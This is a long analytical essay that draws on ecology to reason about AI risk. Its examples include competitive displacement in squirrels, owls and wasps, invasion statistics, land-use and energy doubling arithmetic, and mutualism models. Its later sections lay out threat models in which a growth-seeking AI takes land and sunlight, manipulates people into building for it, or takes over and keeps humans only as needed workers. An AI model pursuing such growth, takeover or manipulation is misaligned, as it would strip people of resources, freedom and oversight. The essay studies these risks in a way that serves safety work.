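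Much of the decline in Britain's red squirrels that people attributed to competition from grey squirrels was caused by squirrelpox. Greys carry the virus, which does them little harm but kills most of the reds that catch it. Stephen Rushton and colleagues estimated in 2006 that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where greys carried the virus than where greys did not carry it.

Evidence from Italy helps separate the effects of competition and squirrelpox. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across much of Piedmont since a release near Turin in 1948, and researchers have not found squirrelpox there. Competition alone therefore seems able to remove red squirrels from a region, though more slowly than when the disease is present. A third species can also reverse the result. In parts of Ireland and Scotland where the pine marten, a native predator, has recovered, greys have declined and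 reds have returned.

### Owls

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests on the Pacific coast of North America. Loggers had already cut down much of its habitat when the barred owl, a slightly larger relative from the east, spread into its range during the twentieth century. Spotted owls then declined sharply, but nobody could tell from the decline alone how much was due to logging and how much to the barred owl.

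David Wiens and colleagues tested this by removing 2,485 barred owls, the spotted owl's competitor, from parts of five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California. They left the other parts alone and compared both with the years before. They reported in 2021 that spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year where barred owls were removed and by 12.1% a year where barred owls remained. At the faster rate, a population halves in five to six years. Both parts had lost old forest, so past logging can't explain the difference.

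The barred owl removals are probably the best experimental evidence that a competitor is pushing a wild vertebrate towards extinction. They are less clear as evidence about an AI that merely consumes, because barred owls also chase spotted owls out of their territories. The removals stopped the spotted owl's decline but produced little recovery, and they have to continue because more barred owls keep arriving. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that allows killing up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. The spotted owl's survival may now depend on help from people, who are stronger than either owl, whereas humans competing with an AI might have no such protector.

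### Wasps

Three species of small wasp in California came closer to competing without fighting. They belong to the genus *Aphytis* and lay their eggs on red scale, an insect that damages citrus trees. *A. chrysomphali* arrived by accident around 1900 and spread through the orchards. In the late 1940s, entomologists released *A. lingnanensis*, from southern China, to control the pest better. Within about ten years it had replaced *A. chrysomphali* almost everywhere. In the late 1950s, they released *A. melinus*, from India and Pakistan. It soon replaced *A. lingnanensis* inland, but not near the coast, where the climate is milder.

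Paul DeBach and Ragnhild Sundby documented these replacements in 1963, but the reason for the last one remained unclear for two decades. Robert Luck and Haggai Podoler then proposed that host size explained it. *A. melinus* can raise daughters on smaller hosts than *A. lingnanensis* can, so it uses up the scale insects before they grow large enough for its rival. This is close to the rule that the species able to live on the fewest resources wins. Red scale also became scarcer as the better competitor took over.

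The wasps didn't need to attack one another for this to happen. People helped the newcomers by breeding and releasing them in large numbers, but that doesn't explain why the newcomers kept their lead afterwards. None of the displaced species went extinct, and each still lives in other parts of the world.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals and modern humans were both intelligent. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into the same regions. Tom Higham and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the two overlapped in Europe for between 2,600 and 5,400 years. Both groups hunted many of the same animals, and the timing makes competition an obvious possible cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

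Other explanations also fit the Neanderthals' disappearance. Neanderthals were few and lived in scattered groups, the climate was unstable, and modern humans may have brought diseases. In simulations that Krist Vaesen and colleagues published in 2019, small Neanderthal populations could die out within 10,000 years through inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck, even without modern humans. By contrast, Axel Timmermann's 2020 model reproduced the disappearance realistically only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting the same resources, and abrupt changes in climate made little difference.

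Neither model is conclusive, because each depends on guesses about population sizes and behaviour that left few traces. "Extinction" is also not quite accurate, since most people outside Africa have between 1% and 2% Neanderthal DNA, which means modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals instead of outcompeting them. An AI could not absorb people by interbreeding, though some writers hope that humans and machines will merge in other ways. At most, the case shows that greater numbers or better methods may be enough for one intelligent population to replace another without planning to.

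### Moravec's robots and the mammals of South America

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used the meeting of North and South American mammals to predict what robots would do to people. "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," he wrote in his book *Robot*, in a passage quoted in the Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). South America was once separate from North America and had marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. According to Moravec, when the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two continents, northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems, wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials in a few thousand years.

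Moravec expected robots to affect people in the same way if markets were completely free. Competition among robot industries for matter, energy and space would push prices beyond what humans could pay, and people would die out even though no robot intended it. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot industries to keep people in comfort and by requiring the industries by law to cooperate. According to Joy, Moravec still expected robots to take the place of humans eventually.

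Older accounts of this meeting of faunas, which palaeontologists call the American interchange, give competition a large part. KALW (2013) retells the biologist E. O. Wilson's description of two similar "dynasties" coming into direct conflict. In his account, both continents had their own versions of shrews, weasels, cats and dogs, and the land could not support them all unless they somehow kept out of each other's way. Even so, neither side had an obvious natural advantage.

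More recent research undermines Moravec's comparison. According to WordDisk's account of that research, South American mammals suffered heavy losses around 5 million years ago, before most of the exchange. The sparassodonts (meat-eating relatives of marsupials) and the native hoofed mammals had already largely disappeared. Better data suggest that they probably never met the northern competitors once blamed for their extinction. When northern carnivores arrived, the ecological roles they filled were mostly vacant. In 2020 Juan Carrillo and colleagues also concluded from the fossil record that extinctions among southern mammals explain much of the imbalance, because they left fewer species that could have moved north.

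Moravec was wrong about other details too. Many southern natives were placental mammals, including the sloths and the hoofed mammals. The replacement took millions of years, not thousands, and some natives did well. About a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, and one has spread as far as Canada. Two large native hoofed mammals, *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia*, lived alongside the northern species until roughly 12,000 years ago, by which time people had also arrived.

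Northern mammals may still have had some advantage. Their ancestors had been through repeated exchanges of species with Asia and Europe, while South America was isolated for most of the past 66 million years. Today about half of South America's mammal genera have northern ancestors. But the encounter doesn't show that superior competitors almost always eliminate the others. Moravec's argument about prices doesn't depend on this encounter.

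### What biological invasions show

Biological invasions are a better guide to how often competition eliminates species than a few famous cases, because they provide a much larger sample and people tend to remember dramatic cases. People have moved thousands of species around the world, and many have spread and now use the same food, light or space as native species.

Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, reviewed theory and data on whether competition from introduced species threatens biodiversity. He concluded that competition is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, globally or in most local communities, and that habitat loss and predation are greater threats.

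In *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, Gurevitch and Padilla (2004) examined the 18,318 species on the Red List, the main international catalogue of threatened and extinct species. They counted how many species were listed under each threat, and a species could be listed under more than one.

| Listed threat | Species |
|---|---|
| Habitat loss or alteration | 6,069 |
| Indirect effects of alien species, such as altered habitat | 172 |
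| Alien species eating them | 161 |
| Competition from alien species | 137 |
| Alien diseases and parasites | 58 |

Competition is listed for 137 species, fewer than 1% of the total, and 100 of them are plants. Habitat loss is listed about 44 times as often. The rows for predators and competitors are close, so they don't show that predators are much worse, and Gurevitch and Padilla found that neither had a clearly greater effect overall. They also warned that an invader's arrival may coincide with a decline without causing it.

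These causes are hard to separate in data from the United States. Gurevitch and Padilla examined 602 plants thought to be imperiled by alien species. They found that only 4% faced alien plants without also facing livestock, other alien plant-eaters or direct habitat damage by people. Almost 40% were Hawaiian plants that faced feral pigs, goats and alien plants together. If competition from other plants were a main cause of decline, more species should have had it as their only problem.

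Their most quoted result, that fewer than 2% of 762 recorded extinctions had alien species listed as a cause, is also their weakest. Clavero and García-Berthou, in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, pointed out that only 39 of those 762 entries had the relevant field filled in. They read the entries one by one and found causes for 170 extinct animals. Invasive species contributed to 91 of these extinctions and were the only named cause of 34. This corrects the figure for invasive species in general, but it does not help much with competition, which Clavero and García-Berthou did not count separately from predation or disease.

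Invaders also have a large role in later counts of extinctions. Blackburn (2019) tested whether alien species were more likely than native ones to have caused recent extinctions on the Red List. According to EcoWatch's *Invasive Species Have Led to a Third of Animal Extinctions Since 1500*, the analysis covered 953 extinctions, of which alien species wholly caused 126 and contributed to about 300. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, a report for IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) reported that invaders contributed to 60% of extinctions, a much higher share, and were the only cause of 16%.

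The 60% may not be a share of all extinctions. Bacher, Galil and colleagues, whose chapter in *Impacts of Invasive Alien Species on Nature, Nature's Contributions to People* is the source of the figure, count 327 extinctions with invaders among the causes and call invaders a significant factor in 186 of them, or 57%. That is close enough to 60% to suggest that the figure covers only extinctions in which invaders played some part. Either way, these totals include extinctions involving cats, rats, snakes and fungi, so they provide little evidence about competition.

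In the IPBES assessment, competition accounts for 24% of invaders' recorded impacts on nature and predation for 18%, but competition less often wipes out a whole local population. Bacher and colleagues report that 11.8% of the predation records involved a local extinction, as did 19.5% of those for hybridisation, in which an invader interbreeds with a native species. The next highest rate is 7.2%, for direct physical disturbance such as overgrowth, so the rate for competition must be 7.2% or lower. Multiplying each mechanism's share of the records by its rate of local extinction suggests that competition has caused at most about four-fifths as many local extinctions as predation.

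For vertebrates that have disappeared worldwide, the gap is wider. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines analyzed every documented vertebrate extinction linked to invasive species (Zimmer, New York Times, 2008). They found that predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of these extinctions, and found little evidence that competition caused any. Sax explained, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor usually has an advantage in only some of the places where the native species lives. A cat that lives mainly on rabbits can also keep killing a rare bird species until none are left.

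In New Zealand, many competing plants arrived without eliminating the native ones. Sax and Gaines counted 2,069 introduced plant species growing wild, about as many as the 2,065 native species, and only three of the natives had gone extinct.

### Extinctions that have not happened yet

Low extinction counts would be less reassuring if many surviving species were already doomed. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for cases where conditions have changed enough to doom a species but its last members have not yet died. Competition could easily create such a debt because it often lowers births or raises deaths only slightly, whereas cats on an island can wipe out a bird species within years. The ecologist Kerry Woods raised this objection to Davis's argument, writing that a lag between cause and effect makes it hard to judge what is happening from the record so far.

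The arithmetic supports him. If competition reduced a plant's numbers by 1.2% a year, the rate at which people declined in the earlier example, a population of a million would take more than 1,100 years to fall to a single plant. Most recorded invasions are much younger than that, so a count of completed extinctions would miss nearly all such declines.

In 2013 Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine looked for a debt of this kind in a Californian landscape that European grasses had invaded. Native plants survived there in scattered patches of poor soil where the grasses did badly. They combined field measurements with a model of how plants die out in such patches and recolonise them. The grasses had shrunk the patches and made it harder for seeds to travel between them, which greatly reduced the native plants' chances of persisting. Even where extinction was the eventual outcome, it could take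 hundreds of years.

An extinction debt is easy to overstate, though, because almost any living species could be called doomed in the long run. Some species that seem doomed will adapt, and conservationists will rescue others. The New Zealand figures alone don't show whether native plants can live with the newcomers or whether most of the losses lie ahead. Field measurements like those in California are better evidence, but they exist for only a few places.

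Local losses are a more useful sign of harm than global extinction. Ricciardi (2004), in a reply to Gurevitch and Padilla, noted that a species typically has hundreds of genetically distinct populations and can lose many of them, along with much of its range, without counting as extinct. The IPBES assessment found 1,215 local extinctions due to invasive species.

### Displacement, range loss and extinction

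Local displacement by competition is well established. It happened in Gause's tubes, in Californian orchards and, apparently without the help of disease, among Italian squirrels. Large-scale loss of range also has good support, especially from the owl removals, although habitat loss or aggression usually plays some part. Global extinction through competition alone is much harder to document. One possible case comes from the Galápagos, where Bacher and colleagues list the black rat as the sole cause of the extinction of two native rice rat species. The black rats may have outcompeted them for food, or may have brought a disease that killed them.

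The record therefore suggests that a stronger competitor will take most of the good habitat, but it gives little support to the claim that it will normally drive the weaker one extinct. Red squirrels hold on best in conifer forests, where greys have less of an advantage, and California's native plants survive on soils that the grasses can't use well. For people, the equivalent would be marginalisation, which would not be benign even if humanity survived.

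How far this pattern applies to an AI depends largely on whether the AI has similar limits. Grey squirrels can't turn a conifer forest into an oak wood, and grasses can't replace poor soil. An AI with advanced technology might be able to change a place to suit data centres or power plants, and a drive to grow without limit would give it a reason to do so. Such changes would remove the refuges that have saved most losing species.

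About 90% of the global extinctions in which invaders were a main cause took place on islands, where native species had small ranges and nowhere else to go. People are more like a widespread mainland species. There are about eight billion of them, spread across every continent, so no single local loss could wipe them out. But if an AI spread across the whole planet, people would have nowhere else to go either.

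## Harm through land, energy and a changed environment

People need space and tolerable conditions as well as food, so an AI that doesn't eat could still harm them by using up the space or spoiling the conditions as it grows. Similarly, someone who drains a marsh to grow wheat takes nothing that frogs eat, but the frogs still die out.

### Human expansion

Humans are the best-documented case of this kind of harm. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that, by weight, 36% of the world's mammals are humans, 59% are livestock and pets, and 5% are wild. The wild share is uncertain because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species, but it is almost certainly well below 10%.

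*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their animals together. People and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals are down to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where much of the research took place.

People achieved this growth partly by taking what wild animals had been eating, but they also used fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and better crops, which added a great deal of energy to the system and raised the human carrying capacity. Wild mammals declined anyway, partly because the extra crops and cattle needed land. So an AI that found new sources of energy could still harm people, because it would need somewhere to put its equipment.

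*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) measures how much plant growth people take from other species. It estimates what plants would produce in today's climate if nobody used the land, and subtracts what remains in ecosystems after land conversion and harvests. In 2020 the difference was 19% of potential growth worldwide, 36% in Europe and 68% on the world's cropland.

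Other species can end up with less plant matter even when plants produce more. On Asian cropland, plants produce about 43% more than natural vegetation would, probably because of irrigation and fertiliser. But harvests remove more than natural vegetation would have produced in total, leaving other species with 37% of what they would otherwise have had. Farming also takes up far more land than towns do. Of the 131.6 million square kilometres in the data, cropland covers 15.7 million and grazing land 47.1 million, while built-up land covers 1.6 million. An AI's power supply might similarly take up much more land than its computers.

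*Global Human Consumption Threatens Key Biodiversity Areas* estimates that human land use could eliminate 1,765 species of land vertebrates (5.9% of the total) and 5,038 plant species (1.6%). These are model projections, and recorded losses are much smaller. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes an analysis by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 extinctions over the past 500 years. Habitat loss was the main cause on continents and is also the main threat to species today. *LIFE*, a 2025 paper on mapping the effects of land-cover change, predicts that land use will remain the largest single threat for at least the next few decades.

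Human expansion has also harmed animals through direct attack. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, attribute most human-caused extinctions before about 250 years ago to hunting and to competition with other predators. The total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, partly because whalers killed so many. The more recent losses from land clearing are a better guide to an AI without ill will, because a farmer who clears a forest usually has nothing against its animals.

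### How many species a smaller habitat can hold

Ecologists often estimate the effect of habitat loss from the species–area relation:

S = cAᶻ

S is the number of species in a habitat of area A, c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. Dividing the number after the loss by the number before it removes c:

S_after/S_before = (A_after/A_before)ᶻ

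If a habitat loses 90% of its area and z = 0.25, the smaller habitat can hold 0.1 to the power 0.25, or about 56%, of the original species, and the other 44% eventually disappear. A 99% loss of area would eliminate about 68%. The result depends on z. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* (Martins and Pereira, 2017) uses z = 0.20 for the example of a 90% loss, which eliminates 37% of species.

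Martins and Pereira think that this formula often exaggerates extinctions because it treats converted land as completely uninhabitable. In their data on birds and plants, some species usually remained even on cropland. Their version adds a number h for how well species can use the converted land, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as well as before. If p is the share of original habitat left, then

fraction of species lost = 1 − (p + h(1 − p))ᶻ

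Suppose that a plot of farmland keeps 70% of the species that a wild plot of the same size would have. With z = 0.25, h is then 0.7⁴, or 0.24, and converting 90% of the land to farmland eliminates about 25% of the species instead of 44%. Land that an AI converted might be less hospitable than farmland. Grass can grow between solar panels, but hardly anything could live on a site that the AI had paved and filled with machinery.

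As with competition, the losses can take centuries. *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups* (Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues, 2016) estimates that an isolated habitat of 10 square kilometres would lose its first bird species within ten years, but take 351 years to lose half of the species it could no longer support. The Swiss canton of Zürich has lost 90% of its wetlands over 150 years. *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants* (Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues, 2020) found signs that some plant species still living there will die out as a result.

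The formula does not give the chance that any particular species will die out, so 44% should not be taken as the risk of human extinction, especially since humans are so widespread. But the human population could fall by a much larger percentage than the number of species. If people lost 90% of their land and lived no more densely on the rest, the population would fall from eight billion to 800 million, about what it was in the mid-eighteenth century.

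### The second species argument

Some writers on AI risk compare people's future position with that of other animals today. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the reasoning. When people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it, because they have superior cognitive abilities. The argument is that AI will surpass people in those abilities and take over their position, and that a future people no longer control will be worth far less. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the future of gorillas depends on what people do.

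AI Impacts also lists objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but has no power. Human dominance may also owe more to culture, which lets people store and share what they learn, than to individual intelligence. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence alone leads to dominance, but they matter less if an AI can already obtain land and energy against human opposition, however it gained that ability. Its drive to grow would then give it a reason to do so, a reason missing from the general argument.

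People also protect other species. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes in central Africa increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 in 2016, largely because rangers and vets looked after them. Wild marine mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades. Stolte reports that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since declined, partly because of conservation. So a dominant species does not always wipe out weaker ones, and sometimes spends money to save them.

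But people save gorillas because they care about them, or because tourists do. An AI that seeks only to persist and grow has no such concern. The gorillas also live in parks whose boundaries people draw and could redraw, and people kept by an AI on those terms would be marginalised.

### Changing the air and the sea

Some of the largest environmental changes in Earth's history came from organisms with no intelligence or aims. Cyanobacteria, microbes that make food from sunlight and release oxygen as waste, helped fill the air with oxygen between about 2.4 and 2.0 billion years ago. Most other microbes of the time lived without oxygen, and it was poisonous to many of them. Algeo and Shen consider a mass extinction highly likely, but there is little direct evidence because microbes fossilize poorly. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and animals' guts, where little oxygen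 reaches them.

The evidence is better for the Late Devonian extinction, about 372 million years ago, which Richards and colleagues used as their example. Algeo and Shen also favour land plants as the cause, and describe how the plants could have harmed life in the sea. Roots broke up rock and released nutrients, which rivers carried to the sea. Algae multiplied, and their decay used up the oxygen in the water. The burial of so much dead plant and algal matter also removed carbon dioxide from the air, which cooled the climate.

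Dodd, Li and colleagues tested part of this account in *Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change* (2026) by measuring phosphate in ancient limestone from Australia, China and Nevada. Phosphorus in the sea rose at all three sites around the time of the extinction. It rose again soon afterwards without another extinction, so phosphorus alone does not fully explain the extinction. Volcanic activity could also have supplied the phosphorus. Algeo and Shen acknowledge that nobody has found clear evidence of an important new group of plants appearing just before the crisis, so the plants are a likely but unproven cause.

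The plants grew on land, while the animals that suffered most lived in tropical seas and shared almost no food or space with them. If the plants were responsible, rivers carried the effects of their growth to those animals. An AI operating where nobody lives could similarly harm people elsewhere, and it might benefit from the changed environment. Machines don't need breathable air, and metal parts corrode more slowly without oxygen and moisture.

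### What AI uses today

AI is growing today because companies build data centres to serve paying customers, not because of any drive of the AI's own. Richards and colleagues consider whether a superintelligent AI could manipulate people into building power plants for it. They recommend the kind of training and software that already helps people resist scams. But an AI might not need to deceive anyone if people found it useful enough to keep building for it.

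The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. Their electricity use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017. AI accounts for only part of this use but much of the recent growth. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Running at full power, this equipment would use as much electricity as about 800,000 average American homes. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026).

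The buildings themselves take up little land. Meta's site in Louisiana, one of the largest, started at about nine square kilometres, and a thousand sites of that size would cover less than 1% of the area that towns, roads and other buildings already occupy. Water use is also small nationally, though it can matter a great deal in a dry district. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres had directly consumed about 66 billion litres the year before, about as much as American farms withdraw for irrigation in under four hours. The power plants that supplied the data centres used about twelve times as much.

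Competition is easier to see in prices. PJM runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 American states and pays power plants in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of these payments, nearly half the total over three auctions, to existing and expected data centres. Customers pay for this through their bills. However, higher demand does not always raise bills. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley found in 2025 that American states where electricity use had grown most tended to have smaller price increases, probably because more sales shared the fixed cost of the grid. Much depends on whether suppliers can add capacity quickly enough. Memory chip manufacturers could not, and they shifted production towards AI servers. In early 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more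 than half in a single quarter.

People can still vote against data centres, an option wild mammals never had with farming. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot on the subject. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mentioned utility bills, water and air pollution.

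AI and people already use some of the same resources, but their growth isn't yet limited by the same ones. Shortages of chips, power plants and grid connections slow the growth of AI. These shortages don't determine the size of the human population, which in most countries depends more on how many children people want. AI's growth has therefore cost people money without reducing their numbers. Much larger growth could change this by taking the land and water that people need for food.

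### How many doublings remain

A rough calculation shows how much larger. Nobody has a precise figure for the power AI uses worldwide, so the calculation starts from 50 gigawatts, slightly more than all data centres combined used on average in 2024. If the true figure is half or twice that, every answer below changes by one doubling.

People use energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20,000 gigawatts. That is 400 times as much as AI uses, so AI's use would have to double almost nine times to match it. Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, based on about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere and the disc of about 127.5 million square kilometres that Earth presents to the Sun. AI's use would reach that level after about 22 doublings.

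Land would run out sooner. A good solar farm delivers roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night and counting the gaps between panels.

| AI power use equal to | Terawatts | Doublings from 50 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| All human energy use today | 20 | 8.6 |
| Output of solar farms on an area the size of all cropland | 157 | 11.6 |
| Output of solar farms on all 131.6 million km² of land | 1,316 | 14.7 |
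| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 | 21.7 |

If AI's power use grew 12% a year, it would double about every six years, matching human energy use in about 50 years and all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 130. If it doubled every year, it would reach those levels in about 9 and 22 years. These are not forecasts, because shortages of materials, factories or builders would probably slow growth well before it reached the second level. But a warning could come late, since half the land would still be free one doubling before solar farms covered all of it.

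An AI could use less land by relying on nuclear fission or fusion, but heat would then become a problem. Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. After 15 doublings, AI would release about 1,600 terawatts, or 3.2 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the combined warming effect of human activity was 2.7 watts per square metre in 2019. Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway, though they absorb more than pale desert sand.

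After about 21 doublings, the machines would release nearly as much heat as Earth now absorbs from the Sun, so Earth would have to radiate about twice as much. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19%. Scaling today's average surface temperature of 15°C by that amount gives about 70°C, not counting any extra warming from water vapour. Many chips keep working at 70°C, so although waste heat does limit growth on Earth, the limit would come too late to protect people, who would die long before it got that hot.

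### Whether the AI would leave for space

In his 2026 essay *The Limits to AIs*, which credits the AI model Claude as co-writer, the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi accepts that AI and people would compete for land. He expects AI to run mainly on solar power, and its panels could take the land people need for farming, leaving them "paneled out". In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole Earth and nothing living would survive.

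Bardi thinks this competition would be temporary. Trees usually outcompete grass by shading it, but grass can grow at altitudes where trees can't. He imagines a similar boundary between AI and people. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people have traditionally lived, and work badly in cloudy forests and at high latitudes. He estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

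Space would then be more attractive to AI than even the good sites on Earth. Solar panels in orbit can receive continuous sunlight, without clouds or seasons, and Bardi estimates their advantage over panels in the best places on Earth at ten to fifteen times. The Moon and asteroids could supply many of the minerals. Getting rid of heat and protecting chips from radiation would be difficult, but he considers both problems solvable. AI might keep some mines and panels near the equator, leaving the temperate and polar regions to people.

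This argument works best for an AI that wants to grow only up to a limit. If orbit had room for everything it wanted and was cheaper than Earth, the AI would have no reason to take farmland. Even an AI that wanted only to persist might spread into space to survive disasters on Earth, though it would be safer still if it also stayed on Earth.

An AI that wants unlimited growth would have reason to use the best sites first, but no reason to stop there. Trees can't survive above the treeline, but solar panels still work in Germany, even though they produce less than in the Sahara. Animals commonly spread into worse habitat once the best is full, and Bardi acknowledges that AI could cover the poorer regions with panels too. It could also expand on Earth and in orbit at the same time, since building in orbit doesn't require dismantling anything on the ground. A population of many AI systems would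 be even less likely to leave Earth completely, because any that stayed behind would have its resources to themselves.

An AI in space with the growth drive would not leave Earth its sunlight, even though Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made this point in 2024 by comparing the AI to a billionaire. Someone with $170 billion could easily spare $77, roughly the same fraction, but does not hand it to every stranger who asks. Some billionaires do give money away because they care about something besides having more of it, but an AI with the growth drive would have no such reason to give anything up. Even the Sun's whole output would not satisfy it for long, because growing from Earth's share to the whole takes only 31 doublings.

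An AI could also harm people without coming back to Earth. If it built enough solar collectors around the Sun, they would block some of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The planet would cool and crops would fail.

Bardi's version of coexistence has drawbacks too. He expects AI to take most of the unmined minerals, leaving people to recycle materials from old cities and perhaps return to farming. The human population would shrink, though he thinks not necessarily through violence, and would never expand into space. More than two billion people live in the world's drylands, which include many of the places he considers best for solar panels. His separation could meet the benign standard for people in the temperate zones if they still governed themselves, but it is harder to see how it could for people whose homes were in the AI's territory.

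## What could give a growing AI reason to leave humans alone

An AI with the growth drive does not care about people, so it would spare them only if that helped it to survive or grow. It might need people to keep it running. It might gain more from trading with them than from pushing them aside. Or it might find that it would lose more by fighting them than it would gain.

### Needing people to keep running

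Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI would see killing all people as foolish because it would depend on them, as people depend on plants for oxygen. This dependence, they argue, would lead to mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. They accept that full automation could end the dependence, but they expect automation to take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software. They also think each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

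AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone now would also be killing itself. Power plants need operators and spare parts. Chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes a global supply chain that relies on knowledge nobody has written down. Some people think chips could last for decades if an AI kept them cool and clean, which would give it longer to build its own supply chain. It would still need working power plants in the meantime.

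The comparison with oxygen is less comforting than it sounds. People depend on plants, but they don't need all of them, and they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age.

#### How many people an AI would need

The simplest model of mutualism takes the competition equations and reverses the sign of the term for the other species. According to Hale and Valdovinos (2021), in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, Gause and a colleague, Witt, did this in 1935:

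dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ − β₁₂N₂)/K₁)

The equation for species 2 has the same form. Each member of species 2 now makes room for β₁₂ more members of species 1 instead of crowding them out. The populations settle at

N₁ = (K₁ + β₁₂K₂)/(1 − β₁₂β₂₁)

N₂ = (K₂ + β₂₁K₁)/(1 − β₁₂β₂₁)

With K₁ = 100, K₂ = 200, β₁₂ = 0.1 and β₂₁ = 0.5, species 1 reaches 126 and species 2 reaches 263, compared with 100 and 200 alone. If β₁₂β₂₁ is 1 or more, both populations in the model grow forever, which real populations can't do. Later models avoid this by letting the benefits level off, as they do for a flower that already gets enough visits from bees.

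Both species in this example are optional partners, so each could survive without the other. An obligate partner would die out alone. Hale and Valdovinos found that in models with an obligate partner, the partnership often collapses if the species that partner relies on falls below a threshold. In some models it also collapses if one partner becomes so numerous that it takes more than it gives.

AI is an obligate partner today. Suppose that a fraction m of its hardware fails each year, and that H people build new hardware at a rate that levels off as H rises. The hardware then grows at a yearly rate of

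bH/(h + H) − m

where b is the fastest possible building rate and h is the number of people who could build at half that rate. This has the same form as the R* model, with people in place of the resource, so the smallest number of people who could keep the AI going is

H* = mh/(b − m)

If chips last five years, m is 0.2. With invented values of 0.5 for b and 45 million for h, H* is 30 million. The AI would have a very strong reason to keep at least 30 million people alive, but if the population fell from eight billion to 800 million, its growth would slow only from about 30% a year to about 27%.

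The minimum number of people that AI systems need is uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, discusses it with Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, and guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. The number could be higher, since the people who make chips need farmers, doctors and teachers.

These people might not be free either. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, imagines workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them, though he doubts people would put up with it. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work. An AI's dependence on people may therefore stop it from wiping them out, but it could still marginalise them.

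#### How partnerships end

Most land plants give sugar to fungi in their roots and receive phosphorus and other nutrients in return. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the history of this partnership across 3,736 plant species. Most lineages have kept it for more than 350 million years, and plants have lost it completely only about 25 times. The loss was stable only where plants had a substitute, such as a different fungus, nitrogen-fixing bacteria or the ability to trap insects.

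A partnership can continue even when one partner has a substitute for the other. Many plants get nutrients from fungi in their roots, but carnivorous plants can also get nutrients from insects. For *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants* (2025), Montero, Freund and Fukushima looked for 75 genes associated with the fungal partnership. The Australian pitcher plant lacked 60 of them, and most other insect-eating plants had also lost the partnership. But *Roridula gorgonias*, which traps insects on sticky leaves, had 67 of the genes and still formed the partnership.

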